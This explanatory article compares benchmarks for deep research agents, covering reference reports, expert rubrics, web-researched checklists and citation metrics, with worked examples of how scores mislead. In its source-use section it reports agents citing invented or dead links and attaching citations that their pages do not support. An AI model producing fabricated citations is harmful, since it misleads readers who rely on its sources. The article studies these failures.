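# Comparing deep research agents by a composite score of report quality and source use

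## What do benchmarks of deep research agents measure?

A deep research agent is an AI system that answers a question by searching the web in many steps and writing a long report with sources. Google released one in December 2024, OpenAI and Perplexity followed in February 2025, and other developers soon published open-source versions, which anyone can download, run and change. *Deep Research Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists several dozen agents. Research groups have built benchmarks to compare them. A benchmark is a fixed set of research tasks (a dataset) and one or more metrics, which are rules that turn a report into a number. Many benchmarks then combine the metrics into a composite score, a single number for each agent, and rank the agents by it.

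### From question to cited report

In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) reduce the agent's work to three actions: it can query a search engine, which returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short extracts; fetch a page and read the full text; or stop. The agent searches and fetches until it has a pool of evidence, then writes the report from it. A deep search agent uses the same three actions to find one specific fact, while a deep research agent has to reconcile sources that disagree and organize a large amount of material.

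Real agents add more organisation to this loop. *Open Deep Research* (2025), LangChain's description of its own open-source agent, discusses a request to compare how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind approach AI safety. The agent first asks the user for missing details, if it needs any, and condenses the exchange into a research brief. A supervisor, which is a language model instructed to delegate, splits the brief into sub-topics (here, the three companies) and gives each one to a sub-agent. The sub-agent researches only its own topic, discards failed searches and irrelevant pages, and writes up its findings with citations. The supervisor then looks for gaps and may order more research. Finally, one call to a language model turns the brief and the findings into the finished report. In earlier versions, the sub-agents each wrote a section of the report in parallel, and the results were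 disjointed. The present design still has a weakness, because every citation passes through two rounds of writing, the sub-agent's and the final one, and can be separated from its claim in either.

Any comparison of agents has to distinguish the backbone model, which is the language model that reads, reasons and writes, from the scaffold, which is the software around the model that plans, calls the search tools and assembles the report. Benchmarks always test a system, meaning one backbone model running in one scaffold. The scaffold alone can make a large difference, as Hugging Face's *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025) illustrates. On GAIA, a benchmark of difficult questions with short answers, Hugging Face's agent scored 55 per cent when it wrote its actions as program code, but 33 per cent when the same set-up wrote them in JSON, a plain data format. Researchers can vary one component while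 holding the other fixed. *CORE* (2026), for example, reports a comparison in which three backbone models, unchanged throughout, ran in several scaffolds.

### Grading without an answer key

Short answers are easy to mark. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question asking which material has a certain band gap and density of crystal defects. The expected answer is gallium nitride, and a program can check for it by matching text.

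A report on the environmental, economic and political factors behind renewable energy in Asia, for example, has no answer key. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that two experts given the same question will write different reports, possibly of equal quality. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls it almost impossible to establish a standard answer to a complex research question. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) sets tasks that require information current on the day of the test, so even an excellent reference answer would soon be out of date.

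Individual claims in a report, however, such as a market figure or a legal deadline, are either right or wrong. Graders therefore break the report down into claims to verify and criteria to check, which requires many separate judgments. Evaluating one agent once on ResearchRubrics takes 2,593 verdicts, one for each criterion. In tests by Du and colleagues, reports from Google's agent contained an average of 111 citations that supported their claims, each of which had to be checked against a web page.

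People can grade these reports, but doing so is slow and expensive. Du and colleagues recruited more than 70 annotators with master's degrees to grade four reports on each of 50 Chinese-language tasks, only to check whether an automatic grader could be trusted. Another language model, called the judge, does the routine grading. It receives the report with instructions or a rubric (a list of criteria, often weighted) and returns a verdict on each point. People mostly write or review the criteria and check a sample of the judge's verdicts.

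### What goes into the grades

Benchmarks differ in their judging criteria, and even more in the terms they use for them. Ben Avraham and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon Web Services, tried to unify these terms. They used language models to extract every separate criterion, 48 in all, from the documentation, prompts and code of four benchmarks. A language model then grouped the criteria by meaning, and each group had to include criteria from more than one benchmark. The four resulting groups were presentation quality, task compliance, analytical depth and source quality.

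One of their test queries illustrates how the groups differ. It asks for a compliance update on the legal status of TikTok in the United States, including how close the deadline is for its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to divest the app's American operations. Presentation quality covers whether the report is clear, fluent and sensibly divided under headings, regardless of its content. For task compliance, the judge checks that the report gives the deadline, as the user asked, and covers what an informed reader would expect anyway, such as the lawsuits against the ban. Analytical depth covers the reasoning, such as whether the report explains the obstacles to a sale and their consequences.

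Source quality consists of citation faithfulness and factual correctness. Citation faithfulness is the share of cited claims that the cited page supports. Factual correctness is whether a claim is true, whatever page the report cites for it. A faithfully cited claim can still be wrong, for example if a report takes a deadline from an old news article and the government has since extended it.

The table sets the metrics of three benchmarks, and DREAM's own, against the four groups, following the classification by Ben Avraham and colleagues.

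| Group | DeepResearch Bench | LiveResearchBench | ResearchRubrics | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation quality | Readability | Presentation and organisation | Communication quality | Writing quality |
| Task compliance | Instruction following, comprehensiveness | Coverage and comprehensiveness | Explicit and implicit requirements, instruction following | Key-information coverage |
| Analytical depth | Insight | Analysis depth | Synthesis of information | Reasoning quality |
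| Source quality | Citation accuracy, number of supported citations | Factual consistency, citation association, citation accuracy | Use of references | Factuality, citation integrity |

Metrics in the same row do not necessarily measure the same thing. LiveResearchBench's factual consistency metric checks for contradictions within the report, so a report that repeats the same wrong figure throughout is not penalized. DREAM's factuality metric compares claims with evidence from the web. Coverage scores do not necessarily reflect accuracy either. For a task on the American market for business AI services, one item in the LiveResearchBench checklist is whether the report provides the market size for 2024 and 2025, and a wrong figure would satisfy it.

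The scheme was bound to reflect what existing benchmarks already graded. It has no separate group for cost or waiting time, although both matter to users. LangChain observes that people do not want a simple request to take more than ten minutes.

### Where the tasks come from

DREAM includes a comparison of agents on tasks from three datasets, and these have quite different origins.

To set the mix of topics for DeepResearch Bench, Du and colleagues began with 96,147 queries that users had typed into a chatbot with web search. A language model picked out the 44,019 that required several rounds of searching and a written report, and sorted them into 22 fields. The benchmark has 100 tasks, 50 in English and 50 in Chinese, divided among the fields in roughly the same proportions as those queries. People with doctorates and senior practitioners proposed new tasks, deliberately harder than the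 users' queries, to test the upper limits of what agents can do. DREAM uses the 50 English tasks.

Wang and colleagues object that DeepResearch Bench tasks often omit the intended audience, format or scope, so two agents, or the same agent on two runs, may in effect answer different questions. Their dataset, LiveResearchBench, has 100 tasks in seven domains, including business, health and law, and took more than 1,500 hours of human work. They first surveyed professionals, academics and members of the public on what they would ask a deep research agent. Experts then drafted the tasks, two commercial agents suggested clarifying questions, and the experts made the wording more precise in response. One task asks for a formal academic report for undergraduates on the evolution of artistic styles from ancient civilisations to the present, and the testers insert the current date when they run it.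 Many tasks require live searching, which limits how much an agent can rely on what its backbone model learned in training. DREAM uses the 80 public tasks.

ResearchRubrics is closer to everyday use. Its 101 prompts fall into nine categories, including consumer questions, historical analysis and technical documentation. Sharma and colleagues took the initial ideas from user forums, question-and-answer sites and brainstorming sessions. The whole dataset took more than 2,800 hours of work, most of it on the rubrics. Each prompt has 20 to 43 weighted criteria, all written by people. One person drafted the prompt and its criteria, a second reviewed them until both were satisfied, and a third made the final adjustments. These "experts" had strong backgrounds in science or engineering and were skilled at designing tasks. They kept to domains they knew but were not necessarily specialists in a given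 prompt's subject.

The datasets also differ in how they handle vague prompts. Wang and colleagues treat vagueness as a defect and edit it out. Sharma and colleagues treat it as one of three kinds of difficulty, along with the breadth of a topic and the number of dependent reasoning steps, and label every prompt for how much it leaves open. In their example of a very open request, a user wants to move into a career with strong future growth and asks what to consider, so the agent has to work out the criteria itself. Both approaches are defensible, since users do ask vague questions and vague questions are harder to grade consistently. But an agent that is good at guessing what users mean could benefit from that skill on Sharma and colleagues' dataset and hardly at all on Wang and colleagues'.

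### The agents that DREAM compared

The comparison by Ben Avraham and colleagues covers 231 tasks, in sets of 50, 80 and 101. It includes three open-source agents, each with a different backbone model.

LangChain Open Deep Research is a scaffold with a supervisor and sub-agents, and users choose the model it runs. Hugging Face built Smolagents Open Deep Research, a scaffold that writes its actions as code, in a 24-hour effort to reproduce OpenAI's agent the day after its release. Tongyi Deep Research, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is primarily a model. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a language model trained specially for research, with 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active for each token (a word or piece of a word). Its scaffold is a deliberately simple loop of thinking, acting and observing.

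The developers' own results are of limited help in choosing between the three agents. Hugging Face tested its agent on GAIA, and the Tongyi team reports scores of 70.9 on GAIA and 43.4 on BrowseComp. Both benchmarks use questions with short, checkable answers, so the scores indicate how well an agent finds facts but not whether its reports are complete, well argued or properly sourced. DREAM grades reports on several metrics and all three datasets, and none of the three agents comes first on everything. Averaging these results would give each agent a single score and produce a clear winner, but it is unclear how that score would help someone choose an agent.

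## How is the quality of a report turned into a number?

A judge needs a standard to grade a report against. DeepResearch Bench uses another report on the same task. ResearchRubrics and two newer benchmarks use criteria that experts wrote or reviewed. In DREAM, an agent searches the web to find out what a good report should contain. Each method produces a score, usually quoted out of 100, but the meaning of that score depends on the standard.

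### Comparison with a reference report

Du and colleagues call their method RACE. For each task, the judge first assigns weights to comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. It does this several times, and RACE uses the average weights. The judge then writes specific criteria for each dimension and weights those too. For the TikTok compliance update, the comprehensiveness criteria include whether the report identifies the law behind the ban, and whether it gives the original deadline and the conditions for an extension.

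Next, the judge reads the report alongside a reference report on the same task and marks both on every criterion. Du and colleagues added the reference because models that graded reports one at a time tended to give them all high marks. The criterion weights combine the marks into four dimension scores, and the dimension weights combine these into one overall mark for each report. The final score is a share:

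RACE score = report's mark ÷ (report's mark + reference's mark)

Multiplying this by 100 gives a score of 50 for a report as good as the reference, 33 for a report half as good, and 67 for a report twice as good.

In the original results, Google's agent scored 48.88, OpenAI's 46.98, Perplexity's 42.25 and xAI's Grok 40.24. Du and colleagues attribute the small gaps to the formula, and advise readers to look at rankings and proportional differences, not absolute values. But the proportional differences are misleading too, because the formula also shrinks them. Grok's score is 18 per cent below that of Google's agent. Converted back into marks, Google's agent earned roughly 96 per cent of the reference's marks and Grok roughly 67 per cent, so Grok earned about 30 per cent fewer marks than Google's agent.

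The reference reports also came from Google's agent, in its April 2025 version, so a score of nearly 50 is about what one would expect when the agent's reports are compared with its own earlier work.

The choice of reference can determine which of two systems ranks higher. Suppose the judge marks out of ten, and system A earns 9 and 5.5 on two tasks while system B earns 7 on both.

| Reference's marks on the two tasks | Average score of A | Average score of B | Leader |
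|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 9 | (0.500 + 0.379) ÷ 2 = 0.440 | (0.438 + 0.438) ÷ 2 = 0.438 | A |
| 3 and 9 | (0.750 + 0.379) ÷ 2 = 0.565 | (0.700 + 0.438) ÷ 2 = 0.569 | B |

The reports and their marks are the same in both rows. On the first task, A's two-mark lead becomes a score lead of 0.063 with the strong reference but only 0.050 with the weak one. B's score lead on the second task is 0.058 in both cases, so it outweighs A's lead only when the first task's reference is weak. Changing the reference cannot reorder two reports on a single task, because a higher mark always produces a higher score. For the same reason, it cannot overturn the lead of a system that is better on every task. It can change the overall ranking when two systems are close overall and do well on different tasks.

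The example assumes that the marks stay the same, but the judge is given both reports at once, and a strong reference might make it stricter. Du and colleagues found that swapping the positions of the report and the reference lowered the judge's agreement with human annotators on which of two reports was better from 71.3 to 69.6 per cent. Removing the reference lowered agreement to 66.6 per cent, which supports keeping one. Removing all the weights made almost no difference (71.1 per cent), so the elaborate weighting seems to contribute little.

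The April 2025 references are still in use. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer agent, uses them for its RACE results from September 2026. Other parts of the method have changed, including the judge. Du and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas *Dr.Credit* (2026), a paper on training research agents, used Gemini 3.1 Pro. RACE scores from 2025 and 2026 may therefore not be comparable, even when they share a reference.

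### Criteria from experts

ResearchRubrics scores a report against criteria weighted from −5 to +5, without a reference report. Weights of 4 or 5 mark mandatory requirements, without which the report is fundamentally flawed, and smaller positive weights mark optional ones. Negative weights are for faults such as factual errors, irrelevance or padding. The judge decides whether the report satisfies each criterion fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). Sharma and colleagues then divide the weighted sum of these verdicts by the sum of the positive weights to get the task score.

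A task might have three positive criteria, weighted 5, 4 and 2, and a factual error weighted −4. A report that satisfies the first criterion, partly satisfies the second, misses the third and avoids the error earns 7 of 11 points, or 64 per cent. If it makes the error, it earns 3 of 11, or 27 per cent. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a study of how agents revise their reports, notes that a report with many faults and few merits can score below zero.

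The half marks raised the three agents' scores by six to eight points. With them, Google's agent scored 67.7 per cent, OpenAI's 66.4 and Perplexity's 56.6. When Sharma and colleagues counted partly satisfied criteria as failures, the scores fell to 61.5, 59.7 and 48.7. The order stayed the same, but a reader who compared figures from the two versions could mistake a difference in scoring for a difference between agents. This is a practical problem because *Dr.Credit* reports ResearchRubrics scores with yes-or-no verdicts only.

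Two reports with the same score can also differ greatly in usefulness. Sharma and colleagues note that a report scoring 60 per cent may have dangerous gaps in the mandatory requirements, or may meet them all and merely lack polish. They can tell the two cases apart because the weights identify the mandatory criteria, but the overall score does not show the difference. Longer reports also tended to score somewhat higher, with correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28 for Google's and OpenAI's agents. Sharma and colleagues could not determine whether the longer reports met more of the criteria or the judge favoured length.

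Li, Du and colleagues (2026) object in *DeepResearch Bench II* that such criteria often only name a topic, as LiveResearchBench's item on market size does, so a wrong answer can satisfy them. Their own criteria include the answer. For example, a report on the loss of workers in small cities has to state that the cause is a mismatch in the structure of jobs. The judge needs no knowledge of the subject because it only has to look for that statement.

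The answers come from 132 review articles and institutional reports by experts. A language model turned each article into a task and a list of yes-or-no criteria. It then checked the criteria by grading the article against them, and started again if the article met fewer than 90 per cent of those on information or analysis. Annotators corrected the results, and specialists spent more than 400 hours reviewing them. The benchmark has 9,430 criteria, about 71 per task. The criteria are unweighted, so the score for a task is the share that the report meets. The overall score is the average over tasks.

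Even without explicit weights, a dimension with more criteria counts for more in the overall score. OpenAI's agent scored 39.98 for information recall, 49.85 for analysis and 89.16 for presentation. Its overall score was 45.40, far below the simple average of the three (59.7), because relatively few criteria concern presentation. Google's agent, running on Gemini 3 Pro, came second with 44.60, but it would lead by 60.0 to 59.7 if the three dimensions counted equally. Tongyi Deep Research, the only one of DREAM's three agents included in this test, came last of eight with 29.89, although it scored 86.13 for presentation.

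Agents are not supposed to consult the article that the criteria come from. The paper by Li and colleagues describes only pass and fail verdicts, but their code repository, *DeepResearch Bench II* (2025), adds a verdict of −1 for a criterion that the report meets with evidence from a blocked source.

A single article is also a narrow standard, because a report earns nothing for equally valid points that the article doesn't make. The choice of article therefore affects the score, much as the choice of reference does under RACE. *RubricAtlas* (2026) addresses this by pooling expert reports of the same type on different subjects and extracting the kinds of analysis that recur in them. Its combined score does not yet include the validity of arguments, because the general rules it tested for judging them need further validation.

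The penalties are much larger in *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity. It has 3,934 criteria and 100 tasks adapted from requests to the company's own agent. Twenty-six specialists, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, developed the criteria with help from a language model. The weights range from +20 to −500, the penalty for dangerous medical recommendations. DRACO's formula resembles that of ResearchRubrics, but the verdicts are yes or no, and any total below zero counts as zero. This floor limits the effect of the penalties. If a dangerous recommendation reduces a report's score from 80 to 0, the system's average over 100 tasks falls by only 0.8 points.

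*An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) applies DRACO's criteria to answers from several models without the floor, so totals can be negative. It also replaces the yes-or-no verdicts with graded marks. In its worked example, two merits add 50 units and one fault subtracts 30.

DRACO also reports an unweighted pass rate, in which avoiding a fault counts as a pass. About a tenth of the criteria describe faults, so an empty report would pass roughly a tenth of the criteria. The seven systems tested ranked in the same order by weighted score and by pass rate. Perplexity's agent came first, with a weighted score of 70.5 per cent and a pass rate of 72.8 per cent. Perplexity also built the benchmark, which invites suspicion, but parts of the procedure worked against its agent. Perplexity drew the tasks from requests where users had been dissatisfied, and sent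 a rubric back for revision whenever its agent scored above 90 per cent on it.

### Checks researched on the web

Experts take a long time to write criteria, and the criteria go out of date. Ben Avraham and colleagues therefore have an agent with search tools write the criteria for each task without seeing the reports.

To measure key-information coverage, the agent researches the question, picks out the essential facts and turns each into a yes-or-no question. The TikTok update has 14 questions, including one on whether the report gives the current deadline as 23 January 2026. The judge answers them from the report, and the score is the share of yes answers. The questions have no weights, so mentioning that TikTok has about 170 million American users counts as much as giving the right deadline.

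For reasoning quality, the agent writes more demanding questions and a plan for checking each one. The plan sets out which line of argument to extract from the report, what outside evidence to look for and how to compare the two. A second agent carries out the plan, starting from ten points and deducting for logical gaps, unsupported inferences and counter-evidence that the report ignores.

Annotators rated these questions from 0 to 1 on qualities such as relevance, clarity and whether anyone could verify the answer. The coverage questions averaged 0.92 and the reasoning questions 0.93, compared with 0.79 and 0.70 when a language model wrote the questions in a single step without searching. The ratings are evidence that the questions are good, but they don't measure whether the judge answers them correctly.

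DREAM's coverage and reasoning metrics rank the three open-source agents in the same order. Averaged over the datasets, Smolagents Open Deep Research scored 75.95 for coverage and 69.16 for reasoning, LangChain Open Deep Research 65.96 and 57.28, and Tongyi Deep Research 57.95 and 45.48. For writing quality, by contrast, the judge applies a fixed rubric without a reference report or any searching, and the three averages all lie between 61.72 and 63.97. The agents may write about equally well, or the scores may be close because the judge had no reference report. Du and colleagues introduced reference reports because judges tended to give similar marks to reports they graded in isolation.

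### Two tests of sensitivity

Ben Avraham and colleagues tested whether their metrics detect defects that RACE does not. In the first test, they chose 20 questions whose answers change quickly and had Smolagents Open Deep Research write three reports on each. One report used information up to December 2025. For the other two, the team told the agent to ignore anything after the start of 2025 or 2024 and removed later pages from its search results. The same agent also wrote the new reference reports that RACE needed for these questions.

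| Average score | Current report | January 2025 cut-off | January 2024 cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM, key-information coverage | 79.35 | 44.80 | 22.34 |
| RACE, comprehensiveness | 50.02 | 50.04 | 44.81 |
| RACE, insight | 50.54 | 48.78 | 41.68 |

With the 2025 cut-off, coverage fell on 18 of the 20 questions, while RACE's comprehensiveness score rose on 10 of them. One question was about the current pope and his policies. Pope Francis died in April 2025, so both older reports were about the wrong pope. Both scored zero on coverage but higher on comprehensiveness than the current report (53.80 and 55.75, against 48.29).

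The difference comes from how the two methods phrase their criteria. RACE requires a report on TikTok to give a deadline but accepts an old one, while DREAM's checklist requires the current deadline. This partly guarantees the result, because the checklist includes a deal that ByteDance signed in December 2025, which a report limited to the start of that year could not mention. The test therefore shows that the checks work as intended on questions chosen for being time-sensitive, but not how often stale information affects scores on ordinary tasks. The checklists also go out of date. A year later, 23 January 2026 is no longer the current deadline, so testers have to prepare new questions, and scores from different dates will be based on different checks.

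With only twenty questions, a single case can noticeably change an average. On a question about an American Bitcoin reserve, the comprehensiveness score rose from 48.34 for the current report to 79.21 for the one with the 2025 cut-off. Without that question, the average would have fallen from 50.1 to 48.5 instead of staying level. RACE's formula also makes declines look smaller. Its insight score dropped by nine points between the current reports and those with the 2024 cut-off, but the marks relative to the reference fell by about 30 per cent. Even compared with that larger figure, DREAM's coverage score fell much further, by 72 per cent.

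The other test concerned reasoning. Ben Avraham and colleagues produced two reports from the same source material on each of 10 questions, such as how a 10 per cent price cut would affect an online shop's sales the following month. One report was sound, while the other read just as fluently but contained planted flaws, such as circular arguments, unsupported causal claims and selective evidence. DREAM's reasoning score was about 40 per cent lower for the flawed reports, and the RACE score was about 9 per cent lower. RACE scored several flawed reports higher than their sound counterparts.

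Here too the formula explains part of the gap. For a report that starts at 50, a 9 per cent drop in the RACE score means a drop of about 17 per cent in its marks, which is still less than half of DREAM's figure. But ten pairs are very few, and the planted flaws closely match the faults that DREAM's second agent penalises. In both tests, DREAM's own developers chose the questions and prepared the reports, using a single agent. Both results favour DREAM, but a test by an independent group, with naturally occurring errors from several agents, would be more convincing.

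### What a score of 60 means

According to a summary on the website Wizwand, an agent called DuMate-DeepResearch scored 58.03 on DeepResearch Bench and 61.95 on DeepResearch Bench II. The two benchmarks use different scales. The first score means that the agent's reports earned roughly 1.4 times the marks of the reports Google's agent wrote in April 2025, and the second means that they met 62 per cent of the criteria drawn from expert articles. A score of exactly 60 would mean the following on each benchmark.

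| Metric | Meaning of 60 |
|---|---|
| RACE | The report earned one and a half times the reference's marks |
| ResearchRubrics | The report earned 60 per cent of the available points, after deductions for faults |
| DeepResearch Bench II | The report met 60 per cent of the criteria, most of them specific findings or conclusions from one expert article |
| DRACO | As for ResearchRubrics, but with no half marks and no task score below zero |
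| DREAM, key-information coverage | The report contained 60 per cent of the facts that an agent considered essential when it prepared the checks |
| DREAM, reasoning quality | An agent deducted four of ten points for faults in the reasoning |

Whether 60 is a good score also depends on the benchmark and the judge. It may be unattainable under RACE, where a perfect report scores only 58.8 if the judge marks out of ten and gives the reference 7. On the leaderboard of Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II*, a version with 130 tasks, 60 would beat the top score of 56.1, but Google's agent reached 67.7 on ResearchRubrics in 2025. On DRACO, the same Perplexity reports scored 70.5 with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge and 50.4 with GPT-5.2.

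## How is the use of sources turned into a number?

Suppose a report gives 23 January 2026 as the deadline for ByteDance to sell TikTok's American operations, and cites a web page for it. A reader might ask whether the link works, whether the page gives that date, whether the date is right, and whether the publisher is reliable. The reader might also ask how many of the report's other claims have a source. Each question needs its own metric, because an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

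| Question | Metric | What the metric misses |
|---|---|---|
| Does the link exist? | Share of links that open or appear in a web archive | Whether the page has anything to do with the claim |
| Does the page support the claim? | Citation faithfulness | Errors on the page, and claims without a citation |
| Is the claim true? | Factuality | Whether a reader can trace the claim to a source |
| Is the source reputable? | Domain authoritativeness | Whether the page supports the claim |
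| How many claims have a source? | Citation attribution | Whether the sources are any good |

### Dead and invented links

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links in reports that two deep research agents and eight models with web search had written for DeepResearch Bench. They requested each address and, if it failed, looked it up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted a failed link as dead if the archive had a copy of the page and as invented if it didn't.

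Depending on the system, 5 to 18 per cent of the links failed, and 3 to 13 per cent were probably invented. Google's agent had the highest rates, at 18.5 and 13.3 per cent. It also gave the most links, about 113 per report, so a long list of sources does not mean that the sources are reliable. The rates for OpenAI's agent were 10.1 and 3.5 per cent, so about two thirds of its failed links had probably once led to a real page.

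Rao and colleagues describe their figures for invented links as lower bounds, which is doubtful because a real page that the archive never saved also counts as invented. The reports date from 2025, so some pages may have disappeared after the agents read them. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) check more directly by comparing the links in a report with the agent's own log of the pages it retrieved. This requires the log, which testers can get from an open-source agent but usually not from a commercial one.

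Bad links are probably the easiest of these faults to correct. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking their own links and tested them on a separate set of expert questions. The share of failed links fell below 1 per cent for all three models, and for GPT-5.1 it fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent. The tool could not classify another 10 to 20 per cent of the links, often because a site blocked automated visitors, but most of those pages opened in a real browser.

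### Support from the cited page

Besides RACE, DeepResearch Bench has a method called FACT, which checks citations. A judge extracts each statement in the report together with its link. If several statements with the same link express the same fact, the judge keeps only one. A program then fetches the text of each linked page, and the judge decides, yes or no, whether the text supports the statement.

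FACT produces two numbers. Citation accuracy is the share of these statement-link pairs in which the page supports the statement, calculated for each task and then averaged. Effective citations are the average number of supported pairs per task. In the original 2025 results, Perplexity's agent had an accuracy of 90.24 per cent with 31.26 effective citations, and Google's had 81.44 per cent with 111.21. A Google report therefore contained roughly 137 pairs, about 25 of them unsupported, while a Perplexity report contained about 35, with 3 or 4 unsupported. A reader who plans to rely on a few citations without checking them would prefer Perplexity's agent, while someone collecting material on a topic might prefer Google's.

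The count has no upper limit, so averaging it with percentages requires rescaling it first. It also tends to favour long reports, and a fact cited to two different pages counts twice. Neither number reflects uncited claims.

Du and colleagues compared the judge with human annotators on 100 pairs. The judge agreed with 96 per cent of the human "support" verdicts and 92 per cent of the "not support" verdicts. This agreement is good, but an agent whose citations never supported its claims would still score about 8 per cent.

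Results for newer models look much worse. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 questions and scored separately whether links worked, whether the pages were relevant and whether they supported the claims. For the 11 commercial models, more than 94 per cent of links worked and more than 80 per cent of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 per cent of the claims. The last metric is misleadingly called "Fact Check", although it measures whether a claim agrees with the cited page, not whether it is true.

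The two methods match claims to links differently, so these figures don't show that citations have become worse since 2025. Onweller and colleagues apply a link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If the page supports only the last sentence, the others count as failures. FACT leaves the matching to the judge. Automatic checkers also differ in what they count as support, so *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) warns against comparing single rates across studies.

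Comparisons within one study are safer. Onweller and colleagues varied the limit on tool calls, such as searches, for two of the models. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6 to 16.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0 to 57.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92 per cent throughout, so checking only that links open and look relevant would not have revealed the decline.

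### Whether the claim is true

DREAM's factuality metric checks a report's claims against new search results instead of the report's own citations. A language model picks out the 30 most important factual claims and writes neutral search queries for each. For a claim that inflation has dropped to 2 per cent, it would search for the current inflation rate, since a query containing the figure would tend to find pages that repeat it. The model then collects passages for and against each claim, and a judge labels the claim supported, partly supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

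Factuality = (supported + ½ × partly supported) ÷ (supported + partly supported + contradicted)

The score excludes unverifiable claims, so an agent loses no points for making them. A report with 12 supported claims, 6 partly supported, 4 contradicted and 8 unverifiable scores 15 out of 22, or 68 per cent. It would score 50 per cent if the unverifiable claims counted as failures.

DREAM's citation faithfulness metric has the same gap. It gives full marks for supported claims and half marks for partly supported ones, but leaves out unverifiable ones. If the judge labels a claim with an invented link unverifiable, the link does not lower the score.

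To show that a claim can be faithful to its source and still be false, Ben Avraham and colleagues compiled 15 pairs of claims, each with one true claim, one false claim and a web page supporting each. One pair contrasts recent data, in which illegal activity makes up less than 1 per cent of cryptocurrency transactions, with a 2019 study that put the figure at 46 per cent for Bitcoin. The team then replaced a growing share of the true claims with their false counterparts. FACT's citation accuracy stayed near 100 per cent, while factuality fell almost in proportion to the share of false claims.

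FACT could hardly have produced a different result, because every false claim came with a matching page and the method only checks the match. The test shows that high citation accuracy is no evidence of truth, but it is much weaker evidence that the factuality metric works on real reports. Many of the false claims are famous myths, such as a flat Earth or staged Moon landings, which are easy to refute with a web search. A few are closer to opinion, such as the claim that warming may be less catastrophic than models predict. The team also fed the claims directly into the metric instead of having it extract them from a report.

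A claim without a citation is not necessarily wrong, either. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) checked cited claims against their sources and uncited claims against the web, using the majority verdict of two models that each judged three times. For OpenAI's agent, 79 per cent of the cited claims matched their source, and 96 per cent of the uncited claims were correct. For Google's, the figures were 73 and 92 per cent. The three open-source agents in DREAM scored 45 to 58 for factuality, but DREAM gives half marks, looks specifically for contrary evidence and covers different tasks, so the gap is weak evidence that those agents are less accurate.

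### The choice of sources

To score domain authoritativeness, DREAM reduces each link to its website, removes duplicates and has a judge rate every site from 1 to 10. Government agencies and leading universities get 9 or 10, established news organisations 7 or 8, ordinary commercial sites 4 to 6, and social media and unverified blogs 1 to 3. The report's score on this measure is the average rating, rescaled to 100.

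Each rating covers a whole site, so a careless opinion column scores as well as an investigation in the same newspaper. A site that the report cites once counts as much as one it cites forty times. Checking a site's reputation would not have exposed all the errors in the false-claim test, where the sources for the false versions included pages on the websites of *Time* magazine and the US National Institutes of Health.

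*DRACO* comes closer to measuring what a specialist would consider good sourcing. On average, 4.8 of its 39.3 criteria per task concern citations, mainly whether the report cites the primary documents for its subject. Perplexity's own agent came first on these criteria too, with 64.6 per cent. Systems from other companies scored between 42 and 56 per cent. All of them did better on presentation, scoring between 58 and 90 per cent. But *DRACO*'s grading does not include opening the cited pages, so a report can earn credit for naming the right document without using it correctly.

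The opposite can happen too. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had a small language model write cited briefs on the topics of 63 research papers, and treated the sources each paper cited as the right ones. When the model worked from a short extract of each source, its citations were faithful 45 per cent of the time if it had found the sources by searching, and 37 per cent of the time if it was given the right ones. However, it cited only 40 per cent of the right sources when it searched, against 63 per cent when it was given them. Chaganti multiplies faithfulness by the share of right sources cited, and this reverses the order, with a score of 0.18 when the model searched and 0.23 when it was given the sources.

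### Citing often and citing well

DREAM combines attribution and faithfulness into a score called citation integrity. A language model first lists the report's verifiable claims, leaving out common knowledge and remarks such as what the next section will discuss. Attribution is the share of these claims with a citation, and faithfulness is calculated on the cited ones. Citation integrity is their harmonic mean:

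Citation integrity = 2 × attribution × faithfulness ÷ (attribution + faithfulness)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so an agent can't make up for bad citations by adding more of them. Ben Avraham and colleagues found that LangChain Open Deep Research cited about 75 to 80 per cent of its claims, but only 10 to 20 per cent of those citations supported the claim. Smolagents Open Deep Research and Tongyi Deep Research cited only about 5 to 15 per cent of their claims, with faithfulness of around 35 to 55 per cent. The table uses illustrative values within these ranges.

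| | Attribution | Faithfulness | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean | Share of all claims with a citation that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites often, badly | 78 | 15 | 46.5 | 25.2 | 11.7 |
| Cites rarely, somewhat better | 10 | 45 | 27.5 | 16.4 | 4.5 |

For the first row, the harmonic mean is 2 × 78 × 15 ÷ 93 = 25.2. The last column is attribution multiplied by faithfulness. It is easier to interpret because it is the share of the report that a reader could confirm by following the links. In both rows it is far lower than the harmonic mean.

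The published integrity scores are lower than those in the table. Across all datasets, LangChain's agent scored 15.92, Smolagents 4.78 and Tongyi 1.03. LangChain's scores on individual datasets ranged from 11.90 to 19.81, which would imply faithfulness of about 6 to 11 per cent. Smolagents scored 2.45 and 2.03 on two of the datasets, which would mean that it cited about 1 per cent of its claims there. The team may have calculated the harmonic mean for each report before averaging, which tends to produce lower scores than the stated formula. Both kinds of failure are still clear, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

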